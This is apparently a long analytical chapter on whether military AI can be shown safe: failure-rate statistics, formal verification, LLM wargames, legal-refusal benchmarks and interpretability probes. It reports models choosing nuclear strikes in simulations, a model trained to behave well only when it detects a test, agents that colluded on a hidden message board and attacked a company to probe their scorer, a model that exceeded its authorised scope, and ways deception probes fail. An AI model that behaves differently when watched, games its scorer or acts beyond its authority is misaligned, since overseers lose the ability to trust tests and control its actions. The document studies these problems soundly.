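A system that fails 1% of the time would complete 299 independent trials without an error slightly less than 5% of the time (0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.0495). After 299 error-free trials, a tester can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. To rule out any other failure rate f with the same confidence, she solves (1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05 for n, the number of error-free trials she needs. This is about 3/f, which statisticians call the rule of three. Ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 error-free trials.

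Whether that is good enough depends on how often people use the system. The last column of the table gives the number of failures at 1,000 decisions a day if the true failure rate is as high as the limit the test supports.

| Error-free trials | Limit on failure rate (95% confidence) | Failures at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 299 | 1 in 100 | 10 a day |
| About 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 a day |
| About 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 every ten days |
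| About 1.1 million | 1 in 365,000 | 1 a year |

The system may be much better than its limit, or even perfect, but the test hasn't shown that. At a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, there is a 95% chance of at least one failure within 30 days. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026), a paper on software agents that act without human approval, warns against confusing a limit per action with a limit over time. It recommends deciding how many failures the operator could tolerate in a period, then working back to the number of trials. An army that could accept one wrongful strike a year from this system would need the number of trials in the last row of the table.

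Any failure during testing also increases the number of trials needed. With one failure, the tester needs 473 trials rather than 299 to support the same 1% limit.

Großmann argues that near-perfect alignment may not be good enough, because even a tiny failure rate produces many failures over millions of uses. Copying makes the problem worse because systems that carry the same network share its flaws. If 200 drones with the same network all encounter a confusing scene, they could make 200 errors at once.

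Trials like these fall far short of what some engineering standards require. Sifakis puts the acceptable failure rate for safety-critical tasks at around 10⁻⁸ per hour of operation, which he considers impossible to achieve with current AI components. To support a claim of that rate by testing alone, a single system would have to run for about 300 million hours, or 34,000 years, without a failure.

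One way to need fewer trials is to make failures more likely during the test. *Is Parallel Programming Hard* (2017), a programming textbook, gives the example of a software bug that shows up in 1% of runs. A programmer needs 458 clean runs to be 99% confident that she has fixed it, but if she can design a test that would trigger the bug 30% of the time, 13 are enough. For a weapon, this means filling the test with smoke, crowds and people carrying things that look like rifles. The method works well, but only for weaknesses whose triggers the tester already knows.

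Another is to take into account what the engineers already know. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), a study of autonomous vehicles, combines test miles with the confidence that engineers had before road testing began. In a simplified version, suppose they are 90% sure that the failure rate is at most 1 in a million. The most pessimistic assumption for the remaining 10% is that the rate is just above 1 in 10,000. About 7,500 error-free trials, a quarter of the usual number, would then give 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than 1 in 10,000.

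Engineers can justify the initial 90% for a jet engine from what they know about metal fatigue and combustion. It is unclear what besides more testing would justify it for an opaque network, so opacity makes testing both more necessary and more expensive.

### When the conditions change

The figures above assume that the trials are independent and come from the same mix of situations as the system's actual use. Both conditions are hard to meet. If a developer cuts 30,000 frames from 100 videos, neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so the evidence may be little stronger than that from 100 independent trials, which would only support a limit of about 3% on the failure rate. And if the developer keeps adjusting the system until it passes a given set of trials, its success on them is weaker evidence of how it would perform on others. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) treats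 this as a realistic possibility, since developers may calibrate a system to pass.

The mix of situations matters even more. Suppose a targeting system always mistakes a tarpaulin-covered car for a rocket launcher, and such cars appear in 1 in 100,000 test images. The system has a 74% chance of getting through 30,000 trials without making this mistake. If such cars were as common in use as in the test, a system making 1,000 decisions a day would make the mistake roughly once every hundred days.

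Then the rainy season starts, people cover their cars, and tarpaulins appear in one image out of ten. The system now makes 100 mistakes a day, although nobody has altered it. The statistics were correct for the earlier images, but the limit no longer applies because it covered the system only under those conditions. The pneumonia network's scores fell in Indiana for a similar reason.

Testers can correct for some changes in operating conditions. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) proposes writing down how likely each condition is and drawing test cases in those proportions. It also offers techniques for existing test sets that don't match them. If a system was tested separately by day and by night, and the army moves to mostly night operations, an analyst can recalculate the overall failure rate. But she can only do this for conditions already listed, which would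 probably not include tarpaulins.

Testing is harder for war than for most civilian uses, because an enemy can change the conditions on purpose. One who learns what the system misreads can produce more of it at will. A fault that appeared once in 100,000 test images may then appear wherever it helps the enemy, and tests under past conditions cannot put an upper limit on how often that will happen.

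Retraining has the same effect, because it changes the system instead of the conditions. A developer who retrains every few weeks would need to run 30,000 new trials each time, unless someone can show that the relevant behaviour has stayed the same.

### Proof instead of trials

A proof would cover the tarpaulins too. For neural networks, however, proofs can be extremely hard to find.

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) studies networks with the same kind of hidden unit as the toy vehicle classifier, max(0, x). Each unit is either inactive and outputs 0, or active and outputs its input unchanged. Once every unit's status is known, the rest is linear arithmetic. But a network with n such units has up to 2ⁿ combinations of statuses. The toy network has two units and at most four combinations, while a network with 300 units has up to about 10⁹⁰.

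No known alternative to going through them is guaranteed to be fast. Katz and colleagues proved that checking even simple properties of these networks is NP-complete. A proposed solution to an NP-complete problem can be checked quickly, but every known general method of finding one can take exponentially long in the worst case.

Their proof turns a famous puzzle into a network. The puzzle has a row of switches and a list of demands, each of which offers three ways to satisfy it, such as "switch 1 on, or switch 4 off, or switch 7 on". The question is whether any setting of the switches satisfies every demand. For each demand they build a small piece of network that computes

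y = 1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃)),

where each q is 1 if its switch is in the right position and 0 if not. The result is 1 if at least one of the three is right, and 0 otherwise. The network then adds up the results. If there are 50 demands, some input produces an output of 50 only if the puzzle has a solution. Anyone with a fast method for checking networks would therefore have a fast method for the puzzle, and computer scientists have looked for one for decades without success.

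*No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, applies this result to alignment and adds a stronger one. Some AI architectures are, in theory, Turing-complete, meaning they can carry out any computation that a computer with unlimited memory could. For these, alignment over all inputs is undecidable, so no procedure, however long it runs, can correctly determine in every case whether a system is aligned. This follows from Rice's theorem, a 1953 result about what one program can determine about the behaviour of others. Agarwal notes that this stronger result doesn't strictly apply to today's language models, which have limited memory and finite numerical precision. For them, the obstacle is the difficulty that Katz and colleagues identified.

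Agarwal combines these results into a conflict between three goals. A verification method should never certify a misaligned system (soundness), never reject an aligned one (completeness), and finish in a reasonable time (tractability). A method can achieve any two of these goals, but not all three. The toy network can illustrate giving up completeness. For every vehicle with heat between 0.8 and 0.9 and length between 0.5 and 0.6, the first hidden unit, heat + length − 1, lies between 0.3 and 0.5, and the second, heat − length, lies between 0.2 and 0.4. The score is therefore at least 2 × 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0.3. Since that is above zero, this short calculation proves that the network labels all of these vehicles military, even though there are infinitely many of them.

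If the ranges are widened to 0.7–0.9 for heat and 0.5–0.7 for length, the same arithmetic guarantees only that the score is above −0.1, so it can't settle the question. The lowest possible score is actually 0.1, and the network is fine. The arithmetic misses this because it treats the two units as independent, although they can't both be at their lowest for the same vehicle. Agarwal ran this kind of check on a small trained network with 32 hidden units. It certified a region covering 49% of the intended inputs but was inconclusive for regions of 64% or more.

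Agarwal overstates one limit of behavioural testing by applying it to every tractable verifier. The example is a system that outputs 1 whenever its input exceeds a threshold, and that counts as aligned if the threshold is at most 0.05. Systems with thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 give the same output for every input outside that narrow gap, so a finite set of queries can easily fail to distinguish them. But a verifier with access to the file could read the threshold. The calculation with heat and length also covered infinitely many inputs without any queries. The argument from queries therefore applies to testers without access to the system's internals, while verifiers with that access face the computational problem instead.

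The NP-completeness of that problem concerns its hardest cases, and many of the networks that engineers care about may be easier. Katz and colleagues showed this with a prototype collision-avoidance system for drones. It consisted of 45 networks with 300 hidden units each, which took in data such as the distance, angle and speed of another aircraft and recommended whether to turn. Engineers had previously tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but Katz and colleagues considered this insufficient to prove that it had no faults.

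Their program, also called Reluplex, splits the problem into cases, based on which units are active, only when it has to. It proved that 42 of the networks never report "clear of conflict" in specified situations with another aircraft directly ahead. It also found an input for which one network gave inconsistent advice. There were already signs of this fault in simulations, and the developers planned to remove it by retraining. Proving one property for 41 networks took about four and a half days of computing, and the program ran out of time on another four. It also used rounded arithmetic, so its proofs were not completely certain. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends the method to convolutional networks, which engineers often use for images.

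Großmann accepts that these are worst-case results and that narrow systems may be verifiable. He argues that the worst case is the right one to consider when somebody promises a general guarantee. This seems correct, but a military buyer doesn't always need a general guarantee. She might want proof that a weapon never fires at a point outside a given set of coordinates, or that it always stops when it receives an abort signal. Engineers can state both requirements precisely and can often enforce them with conventional code around the network.

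The collision-avoidance proofs were possible because "directly ahead" can be translated into a range of distances and angles, but "civilian" cannot. Großmann discusses a proposal called Guaranteed Safe AI, which tries to solve this problem by combining a formal safety requirement with a mathematical model of the world and a program that checks one against the other. He points out that the guarantee is only as good as the model. Engineers might prove, for example, that a missile attacks only sources of a particular radar signal. The proof would protect a hospital only if the model was right that no hospital has such a radar on its roof.

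## Do results from test scenarios carry over to real use?

To study how an AI system would behave in a war, researchers write imaginary crises and have the system play through them. Most of these experiments use language models, the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) reports that US national security customers already use enterprise versions of commercial models, and that developers are working on tools to help senior officials plan for scenarios and compare courses of action. A language model used this way is a decision-support system. It doesn't fire weapons, but bad advice from it could help start or widen a war.

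### Early wargames

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment in which copies of a single language model ran eight imaginary countries. Each country had a colour for a name, a short history and some goals. Over 14 simulated days, the copies chose from 27 actions, from trade talks to a nuclear strike, and a separate model described the consequences. The prompt (the text given to the model) stated that the actions would have real-world consequences and didn't mention a simulation. The researchers ran each of five models ten times in each of three starting situations, for a total of 150 simulations.

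They scored each action by severity: −2 for de-escalation, 0 for keeping the status quo, 4 for posturing, 12 for non-violent escalation, 28 for violence and 60 for nuclear use. The table shows results from the neutral situation, in which nobody had attacked anybody. Each count is the total for all eight countries, averaged across simulations.

| Model | Non-violent escalations | Violent actions | Nuclear actions | Average escalation score |
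|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 64.1 | 11.4 | 1.2 | 20.9 |
| GPT-4 | 36.5 | 0 | 0 | 9.8 |
| Claude 2.0 | 10.0 | 0.2 | 0 | 4.8 |
| Llama-2-Chat | 7.0 | 6.0 | 0.4 | 4.4 |
| GPT-4-Base | 33.2 | 16.3 | 20.4 | 19.1 |

All five models escalated at the start, and none showed a statistically significant de-escalation over the 14 days in any of the three situations. GPT-4-Base used nuclear weapons far more than the others, once explaining, "We have it! Let's use it." It was the only model not trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a model towards answers that people rate highly. Rivera and colleagues point out that GPT-4-Base isn't representative of the models companies release as products.

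The average score is a poor guide to a system's worst conduct, because five non-violent escalations count as much as one nuclear strike. GPT-4-Base took 17 times as many nuclear actions as GPT-3.5 but scored slightly lower, since GPT-3.5 made so many smaller escalations. GPT-4 scored twice as high as Llama-2-Chat without using any violence. The number of nuclear actions is a better guide to whether a system would launch a nuclear weapon.

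Such numbers are also hard to judge without knowing what people would have done. For *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) recruited 214 national security experts to play through a fictional crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan. The experts played in 48 teams, which made decisions in two rounds, with 21 possible actions. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o then played the same game separately, each simulating a discussion among six team members before stating the team's decision. The researchers ran 80 simulated games for each configuration.

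GPT-3.5 showed no statistically significant difference from the experts in how often it chose 16 of the 21 actions. The count was 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. These counts may overstate the agreement, since a comparison with only 48 human teams could easily miss a real difference. The models were not consistently more aggressive than the experts. All three were more likely to order ships to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to let a new AI weapon do the targeting.

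The simulated teams were poor imitations of human ones in other ways. Lamparth and colleagues described the players as pacifists in some games and as aggressive sociopaths in others, but the outcomes did not differ significantly. The simulated discussions had a "farcical harmony", with little of the disagreement that a planning team is supposed to produce.

### A nuclear crisis with a deadline

Those models are several generations old. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used three newer ones (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) as the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model also played itself once, making 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, each side assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which didn't have to match.

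The actions formed a ladder from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne scored the options, giving 125 to nuclear threats and alerts, 450 to the use of tactical nuclear weapons, 850 to the threat of strategic strikes and 1,000 to full nuclear war, but the models received only verbal descriptions. In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons. No model ever picked any of the eight options that conceded something to the opponent, even when losing.

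GPT-5.2 behaved very differently depending on whether a game had an explicit deadline. Its median peak was 175 in the nine of 21 games without one and 900 in the rest. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in all of its deadline games. A tester who had run only the open-ended games would have called the model cautious, perhaps too cautious, since it lost all four that it played against other models.

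GPT-5.2's opponents made this mistake during the tournament. In one deadline game, GPT-5.2 spent 18 turns threatening more than it carried out. Gemini cited this record in its written assessment and predicted a conventional attack on turn 19. With time running out, GPT-5.2 instead chose an expanded nuclear campaign.

There are some reasons for caution about this result. GPT-5.2 reached full nuclear war twice, both times through a simulated accident. Payne's rules occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more extreme one, which turned GPT-5.2's choices of 725 and 950 into 1,000, the value for full nuclear war. Gemini chose full nuclear war deliberately once. Payne also acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from the rest of each scenario. GPT-5.2's deadline games included a threat to the regime's survival and the fear of a first strike, while its open-ended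 games concerned alliances and shifts in power. A cleaner experiment would run the same scenario with and without the sentence that sets the deadline.

Payne suspects that RLHF gave GPT-5.2 a high threshold for escalation, which enough pressure could overcome, though he says nobody outside OpenAI can prove this. His advice to anyone testing a model for restraint is to vary the time pressure as well as the scenario and the opponent, and it applies whether or not his explanation is right.

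### How much the wording matters

Elbaum and Panter reran the neutral scenario from Rivera and colleagues but changed the instructions. They used Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, and ran each version of the prompt ten times. The original prompt was about 1,800 words long, and each addition was about 50 words or fewer.

With the original wording, the average escalation score was 6.37. Adding a summary of research on escalation lowered it by 8%. Asking the model to write down how it would balance its objectives against the risk of provoking an adversary lowered it by 28%, and asking it to write about de-escalation lowered it by 57%, to 2.76. Reducing the model's temperature, a setting that controls how random its output is, from 1 to almost 0 cut the score by 48%.

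They conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature, because users with no technical training can make these changes for free. This is a fair reply to anyone who treats the earlier scores as fixed properties of the models. But it also means that each test result applies only to a model with a particular prompt. If adding 50 well-chosen words can halve the score, different wording might double it. An order written in a real crisis will contain wording that nobody has tested.

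The evidence for safety is also limited. Elbaum and Panter used one model and did not measure whether the calmer countries achieved their objectives. Nuclear actions fell to zero with the de-escalation prompt, but ten simulations are too few to rule out nuclear use in as many as one in four, by the earlier calculation for error-free trials.

Sensible instructions can also have unexpected effects. Lamparth and colleagues compared briefings with and without three priorities from the president: protect American service members, limit damage to the aircraft carrier's group, and avoid escalation, in that order. When the briefing included these priorities, GPT-3.5 fired at Chinese vessels more often. GPT-4 and GPT-4o didn't, but they became less likely to choose to fire only if fired upon. Perhaps this is because avoiding escalation came last on the list. Even so, someone drafting that briefing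 might have expected the priorities to make the models more careful.

### What a wargame can show about values

It isn't obvious whether a wargame measures a model's own values or those of the role it was given. Payne's instructions described one of the two leaders as unpredictable, and one scenario included a warning to the rising power that its opportunity might not come again. Models repeated both points in their reasoning when they escalated. A person who launches missiles in a board game hasn't shown a willingness to kill millions of people. Similarly, a language model playing an unpredictable leader may just be producing text that suits the role.

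Rivera and colleagues expect military users to give their models goals and background too, which seems right. A staff officer who asks a model for options will also assign it a role, and that role will shape the advice her commander receives. A wargame can therefore be a reasonable sample of how a model behaves under a certain type of instruction. It is weaker evidence that the model holds or lacks a value, because so much of the motivation comes from the prompt.

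Comparing a model's advice across versions of one scenario would probably be more informative than any single score. For instance, a tester could find a scenario in which a model recommends shelling an ammunition depot, then write a second version that adds a school next door and a third that has no school but changes the name of the model's country from Red to Green. If the model gives weight to civilian harm, its advice should change in the second version and stay the same in the third. If its advice changes with the name but not with the school, the model has a fault, whatever role it was playing.

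Country names seem to affect how models act. Elbaum and Panter describe a study by Jensen and colleagues that tested seven models on 400 geopolitical scenarios. The models acted most aggressively when playing the United States or the United Kingdom. Some of that could be reasonable, since a powerful country has different options from a weak one. To isolate the effect of the name, a tester would need to change only the name and keep the military balance the same.

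### Refusing unlawful orders

A country can escalate lawfully in self-defence, and soldiers can commit war crimes in a small conflict that never escalates, so some researchers have tested models on the law itself. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) describes an experiment in which eight models received 322 prompts that openly asked for help violating IHL, such as advice on targeting civilians or using prohibited weapons. Most models refused more than 90% of the prompts, and the best, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini, refused more than 98%.

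A model that refused 98% of 322 prompts still answered about six. The larger problem is that the violations were so easy to recognise. In real use, someone might ask a model to rank five buildings in a town by how much their loss would damage local morale. The request doesn't mention civilians or the law, but a model that ranks a block of flats first has helped that person choose an unlawful target.

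*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) raises a similar objection to work by Mavi and colleagues, who gave models unlawful targeting orders and proposed using refusals as a proxy for legal alignment. Because real conflicts have grey zones as well as clear red lines, the paper examines the legal and moral risks of a whole sequence of actions in a changing environment. This is closer to how a campaign can go wrong, when each step looks acceptable given the one before.

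Models can also refuse too often, so a test of unlawful orders needs some lawful ones, like the companion clips in the surrender test. *ARMOR 2025* (2026) is a benchmark, or standard set of test items, that measures accuracy as well as refusal. Its 519 prompts come from US doctrine on the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics. Its developers tested 21 models and found substantial variation and systematic failures to follow the doctrine. A model's failure on questions like these is a good reason not to use it for legal advice, but success would be weaker evidence that it obeys the law while doing other work.

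Whether results carry over may also depend on which version of a model researchers can test. *WARBENCH* (2026), another benchmark, uses extreme scenarios to look for blind spots about international law. It notes that testing commercial models on military scenarios may raise issues under the companies' terms of service. A military customer could have a version with different instructions and safeguards, so results from the public version might not apply to it.

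### Signs of a test

Every experiment described so far assumes that a system behaves in a test as it would in real use. An evaluation-aware system breaks this assumption by behaving differently in tests, like a driver who slows down only for speed cameras. Evaluation awareness can arise without consciousness, or even an explicit thought about tests, if training has made the network sensitive to some pattern that is more common in tests than in real use.

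Clues that a scenario is a test can be hard to avoid. Rivera and colleagues told the models in their experiment that actions would have real-world consequences, but the prompt also included countries called Red and Purple. The models' actions alone can't show whether any of them responded to that clue.

*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) analyses how evaluation awareness affects a behavioural test. The evaluator observes a finite set of exchanges, each made up of inputs and the system's responses. Each response can depend on the exchange so far and on a *signal*, which is anything the system can detect that correlates with being in a test, such as a standard opening message, unusually tidy formatting or sensor data with too little noise.

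In this framework, a hypothesis describes how the system would behave in every possible situation. One hypothesis about a weapon is that it always spares soldiers who surrender. Another is that it spares them when the signal is present, and otherwise shoots them if that is faster. If every test contains the signal, these two hypotheses predict the same results with the same probabilities. Santos-Grueiro calls such a group an indistinguishability set. When the weapon passes, the evaluator learns that one hypothesis in the set is true, but not which one.

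His theorem has three assumptions:

- The evaluator observes behaviour in only a finite set of exchanges.
- The system is flexible enough for its behaviour to depend on the signal.
- At least two hypotheses agree on everything the evaluator can observe and differ somewhere else.

Under these assumptions, no behavioural test of that kind can establish which hypothesis is true. Santos-Grueiro proves this by writing out the probability of any recorded exchange, which depends on the evaluator's inputs, how often the signal occurs in tests, and how the system responds to both. All three are the same under both hypotheses, so the probability of each possible record is too, and no method of analysing the records can tell the hypotheses apart.

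The third assumption nearly assumes the conclusion. The theorem would also hold without a signal, because any finite test leaves some situations out. But the signal limits how much statistics can help, because even a million extra trials with the signal present would give the tester no information about what happens without it.

Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with simulated robots that have to cross a grid without falling into lava. Blue guardrails always surround the bridge in the tests, but only half the time in real use. One robot avoids lava however many guardrails it detects, while the other takes a risky shortcut when it detects few. Over 100,000 test episodes each, the careful robot failed 0.009% of the time and the risk-taking robot 0.008%. Over the same number of episodes in real use, the rates were 0.024% and 48%.

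### Making a test look real

The same framework shows how a tester could reduce the problem. Let *I* be the amount of information that the available signs give about whether a situation is a test or real use, if both are equally likely beforehand. It is zero if they give no clue, and about 0.69 if they settle the matter. Santos-Grueiro shows that

difference in behaviour ≤ √(2 × *I*),

where the difference is the largest gap between the two settings in the probability of any action.

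For example, suppose the only clue is a date format that appears in 55% of tests and 45% of real missions. Then *I* is about 0.005, so the probability of any action can differ by at most 10 percentage points between the two settings. The tester is better off than this limit suggests, because the format is missing from 45% of her tests. A system that misbehaved only when the format was missing would have many chances to do so during testing. If the format appeared in 95% of tests and 5% of missions, the limit would rise to 99 points and rule out almost nothing.

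Testers therefore have good reason to make tests resemble real use as closely as possible. For a decision-support system, they could replay data from past operations, or run the system during a live operation without showing its advice to anyone. Realistic testing is much harder for a weapon, because testers cannot stage a real attack on people. The formula also counts every clue the system could detect, including ones the tester has never noticed.

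### A model trained to switch

To show that a language model can behave like the second robot, Santos-Grueiro further trained a small one, Llama-3.2-3B, on about 1,500 examples. An opening message indicated whether the setting was evaluation or deployment (real use). The correct output was the label REFUSE for evaluation and COMPLY for deployment, whatever the user had asked. On new requests with the same two opening messages, the model produced the right label every time.

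He then rephrased the opening messages while keeping their meaning. In 2,880 trials, split evenly between the two settings, the model produced the right label 15.9% of the time. Two-thirds of its outputs contained neither label. When a rephrased message indicated deployment, the model wrote REFUSE 501 times and COMPLY once.

Santos-Grueiro presents this as an existence proof, and it does show that a modern model can contain a switch of this kind. Making one takes little data and a single graphics processor. He also uses the result to dispute the argument that training favours simple rules and would tend to eliminate conditional ones. It is less convincing for that purpose, because he rewarded the model for following a conditional rule, and ordinary training might not.

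He also reads too much into the rephrased trials. He says that in about 84% of them the model selected a different policy from the one it showed under explicit evaluation, but most of those outputs had no valid label, so they may not reflect any policy. This switch depended on exact wording, so a tester would have noticed that something was wrong just by rephrasing her messages. A switch that responded to the meaning of the messages would be harder to detect.

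### Evaluation awareness without a deliberate switch

Großmann cites an experiment on models that nobody had trained to change their behavior on command. Deckenbach and colleagues (2026) trained the models further on texts that describe evaluation procedures, and the models then refused harmful prompts more often on safety benchmarks. This suggests that evaluation awareness can inflate safety scores. Research papers and news articles also describe such procedures, so similar texts could easily end up in ordinary training data.

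Evaluation awareness can also increase during training. In September 2025, Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI reported that the measured rate of evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental training run. One run can't establish a general trend, and a model could recognise a test without acting any differently. But the rise was large enough that a developer shouldn't assume a measurement from early in training still holds at the end.

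A tester can check whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour by running the same item with and without a suspected clue. If the model spares a surrendering soldier in both versions, that clue isn't responsible for the good result. The method works only for clues the tester has thought of, and removing one may leave others in place.

### Inferring motives from records

In July 2026, OpenAI agents (models that carry out long tasks using software tools) attacked Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation, causing damage outside the test. METR investigated the attack and reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Großmann notes that METR described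 the event as a "misalignment incident".

METR concluded that the agents' main motive for the attack seemed to be understanding the scorer, the part of the evaluation that graded them, rather than stealing the answers. "Motive" here can mean whatever best explains a pattern of actions.

Records can help separate these two explanations because agents should behave differently under each. Agents trying to get the answers should mostly search for solutions and stop once they have them. Agents trying to understand the scorer should focus on how it awards marks, even when answers are within reach. Messages between agents are particularly useful if other agents acted on them, since an investigator can compare what an agent wrote with what happened next. They are still an imperfect record of what caused the behaviour, because a model's written reasoning can be unreliable.

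It's hard to tell from this incident how the agents would behave elsewhere. Without an evaluation, they would have had no scorer to investigate, so the incident doesn't show that they would break into companies while doing routine office work. But the break-in was real, and systems are scored outside tests too. An army might judge a targeting system by how many targets it finds in a day. If the system can influence that number, it may find ways to raise it that nobody intended.

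### When a system fails the test

Tests can still reveal serious faults before a release. In September 2026 Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October, after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Staying within scope is useful to test because a developer can list in advance what a model may do, then check its actions against the list.

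Evaluation awareness usually makes a failure in testing more worrying, because a system that behaves better when it detects a test will tend to do worse in real use than in testing. However, some systems may behave worse because a scenario seems fictional, which could explain some of the nuclear strikes in the wargames. A tester can check for this by repeating the scenario with more realistic details. If the system still exceeds its authority, she has good grounds to keep it out of service, even if she can't determine why it does so.

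## Can researchers read a system's aims from its internal workings?

Santos-Grueiro's theorem applies to testers who observe only behaviour, but someone with the system's files can also record every number the network computes to produce an answer. Two systems that always give the same answers in tests may compute them differently. Interpretability researchers try to work out what those numbers represent, and some hope to identify a system's aims from them.

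Activations are the numbers a network computes as it processes an input. Unlike parameters, which stay the same after training, activations change with every input. In the toy vehicle classifier, for example, a vehicle with heat 0.9 and length 0.6 produced activations of 0.5 and 0.3 in the two hidden units. A language model splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and computes thousands of activations for each token at each layer.

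### Probes

A probe is a simple classifier that detects whether a piece of information is present in a network's activations. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether the activations of a language model that ranks targets carry the information that a building is a hospital. She collects a few hundred reports on buildings, half of them about hospitals, runs the model on each, and records the activations at one layer. She then fits

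z = w·a + b

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

where a is the list of activations, w is a list of weights, b is a constant, and p is the estimated probability that the report is about a hospital. The product w·a multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results. With only two activations, weights of 2 and −1, and b = −1, a report with activations of 1.5 and 0.5 gives z = 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, so p is 0.82. A report with activations of 0.2 and 0.6 gives z = −1.2 and p = 0.23. Fitting changes only the probe, and the language model stays as it was.

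In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) used the same method to train probes to separate deceptive from non-deceptive arguments written by language models. The probes did no better than chance on models with 1.5 billion parameters, but reached 70–80% accuracy on models with more than 7 billion and over 90% on the reasoning versions of those models.

A probe with an excellent overall score can still miss much of what it is meant to catch. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested probes on records of AI agents at work, and its probe for falsification had an AUC of 0.979. But when the alarm threshold was set to give false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, the probe caught only 56.8% of the records that contained falsification. At a 1% false alarm rate, it caught 18.9%. If an army checked 1,000 records of one turn each, and 10 were falsified, the 2% threshold would produce about 6 correct alarms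 and 20 false ones, and the probe would miss the other 4 falsified records.

Probes can also fail badly on kinds of deception that were missing from the examples used to fit them. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) collects results from several studies. In one, probes had AUCs of 0.96 to 0.999 on strategic deception they had not been fitted on. In another, the average AUC on unfamiliar material fell to 0.376, worse than guessing, after developers trained the models further with rewards for answers that a program could check. Nobody had trained those models to fool the probes.

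The paper's experiments suggest how this can happen. When a model answers honestly, the true answer and the answer it is about to give are the same, so a probe fitted only on honest answers could be detecting either. When the model answers falsely, the two differ, and a probe that learned to detect the answer the model is about to give produces reversed results. On deceptive answers, probes fitted only on honest ones scored near zero at the final layer, while probes fitted on a mixture of honest and deceptive answers reached an AUC of 1.000. The mixed probes reached that score even on a model that had learned through rewards to answer falsely every time, so information about the true answer was still present inside the model. But fitting the better probe requires examples of the system deceiving someone, and an auditor who suspects a hidden aim that has never shown itself has no such examples.

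### More features than neurons

It would be convenient if each hidden unit, or neuron, represented one thing. Usually it doesn't. One reason is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions. (A feature here is any property of the input that the activations represent, and a layer has as many dimensions as it has neurons.)

A layer with two neurons seems to have room for only two features, but it can hold three if each one is a direction instead of a neuron:

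- hospital: (1, 0)
- school: (−0.5, 0.87)
- bridge: (−0.5, −0.87)

These directions are 120 degrees apart, so a feature is easy to identify when it is the only one present. If a report mentions both a hospital and a school, the activations add up to (0.5, 0.87). A weak trace of "hospital" alone would also give the first neuron a value of 0.5, so someone who watched only that neuron couldn't tell the two cases apart. Superposition works for the network because most texts mention only a few of the many things it can represent, so features seldom interfere with each other.

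A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to separate the features again. It is a second network, which researchers train on the activations of the first. It converts each list of activations a into a much longer list of feature strengths f, none of them negative and most of them zero, then uses these to rebuild the activations as â. Training minimises

|a − â|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …).

The first part is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, and the constant λ sets how much it counts.

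In the example, an SAE can rebuild the activations (1, 0) perfectly from "hospital" at strength 1. Because the three directions add up to zero, it can also rebuild the same activations perfectly from "hospital" at strength 2 with "school" and "bridge" at strength 1 each. The penalty is λ for the first version and 4λ for the second, so training favours the version that uses only "hospital".

The penalty also makes SAEs miss weak features. For a single feature with a true strength of s, the value that minimises the total is s − λ/2, or zero if s is smaller than λ/2. With λ = 0.2, a feature of strength 0.08 disappears from the list, however much it matters to the output.

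Researchers usually name the features that survive by looking at the texts that activate each one most, so the name is a hypothesis. A feature that responded to hospitals in every text an analyst looked at might actually respond to any large public building.

### Circuits and steering

Researchers use circuit tracing to learn what a network does with its features, which a list of them doesn't explain. The method follows contributions through the calculation. In the toy network, the score of 0.8 consists of 1.0 from the first hidden unit and 0.3 from the second, minus the constant 0.5. The first unit's value of 0.5 in turn consists of 0.9 from heat and 0.6 from length, minus 1. For a large network, researchers use learned features in place of neurons, calculate how much each contributes to later features and to the output, and drop the small contributions. The resulting diagram, called an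 attribution graph, describes how the network handled one input and can't include anything the learned features failed to capture.

Researchers can check such explanations by steering, which means changing the activations while the network is running and seeing how the output changes. To find a direction for honesty, for instance, they can average the activations over honest answers and subtract the average over dishonest ones. They then add a multiple of that difference to the activations on a new input. Removing a direction instead of adding one is called ablation.

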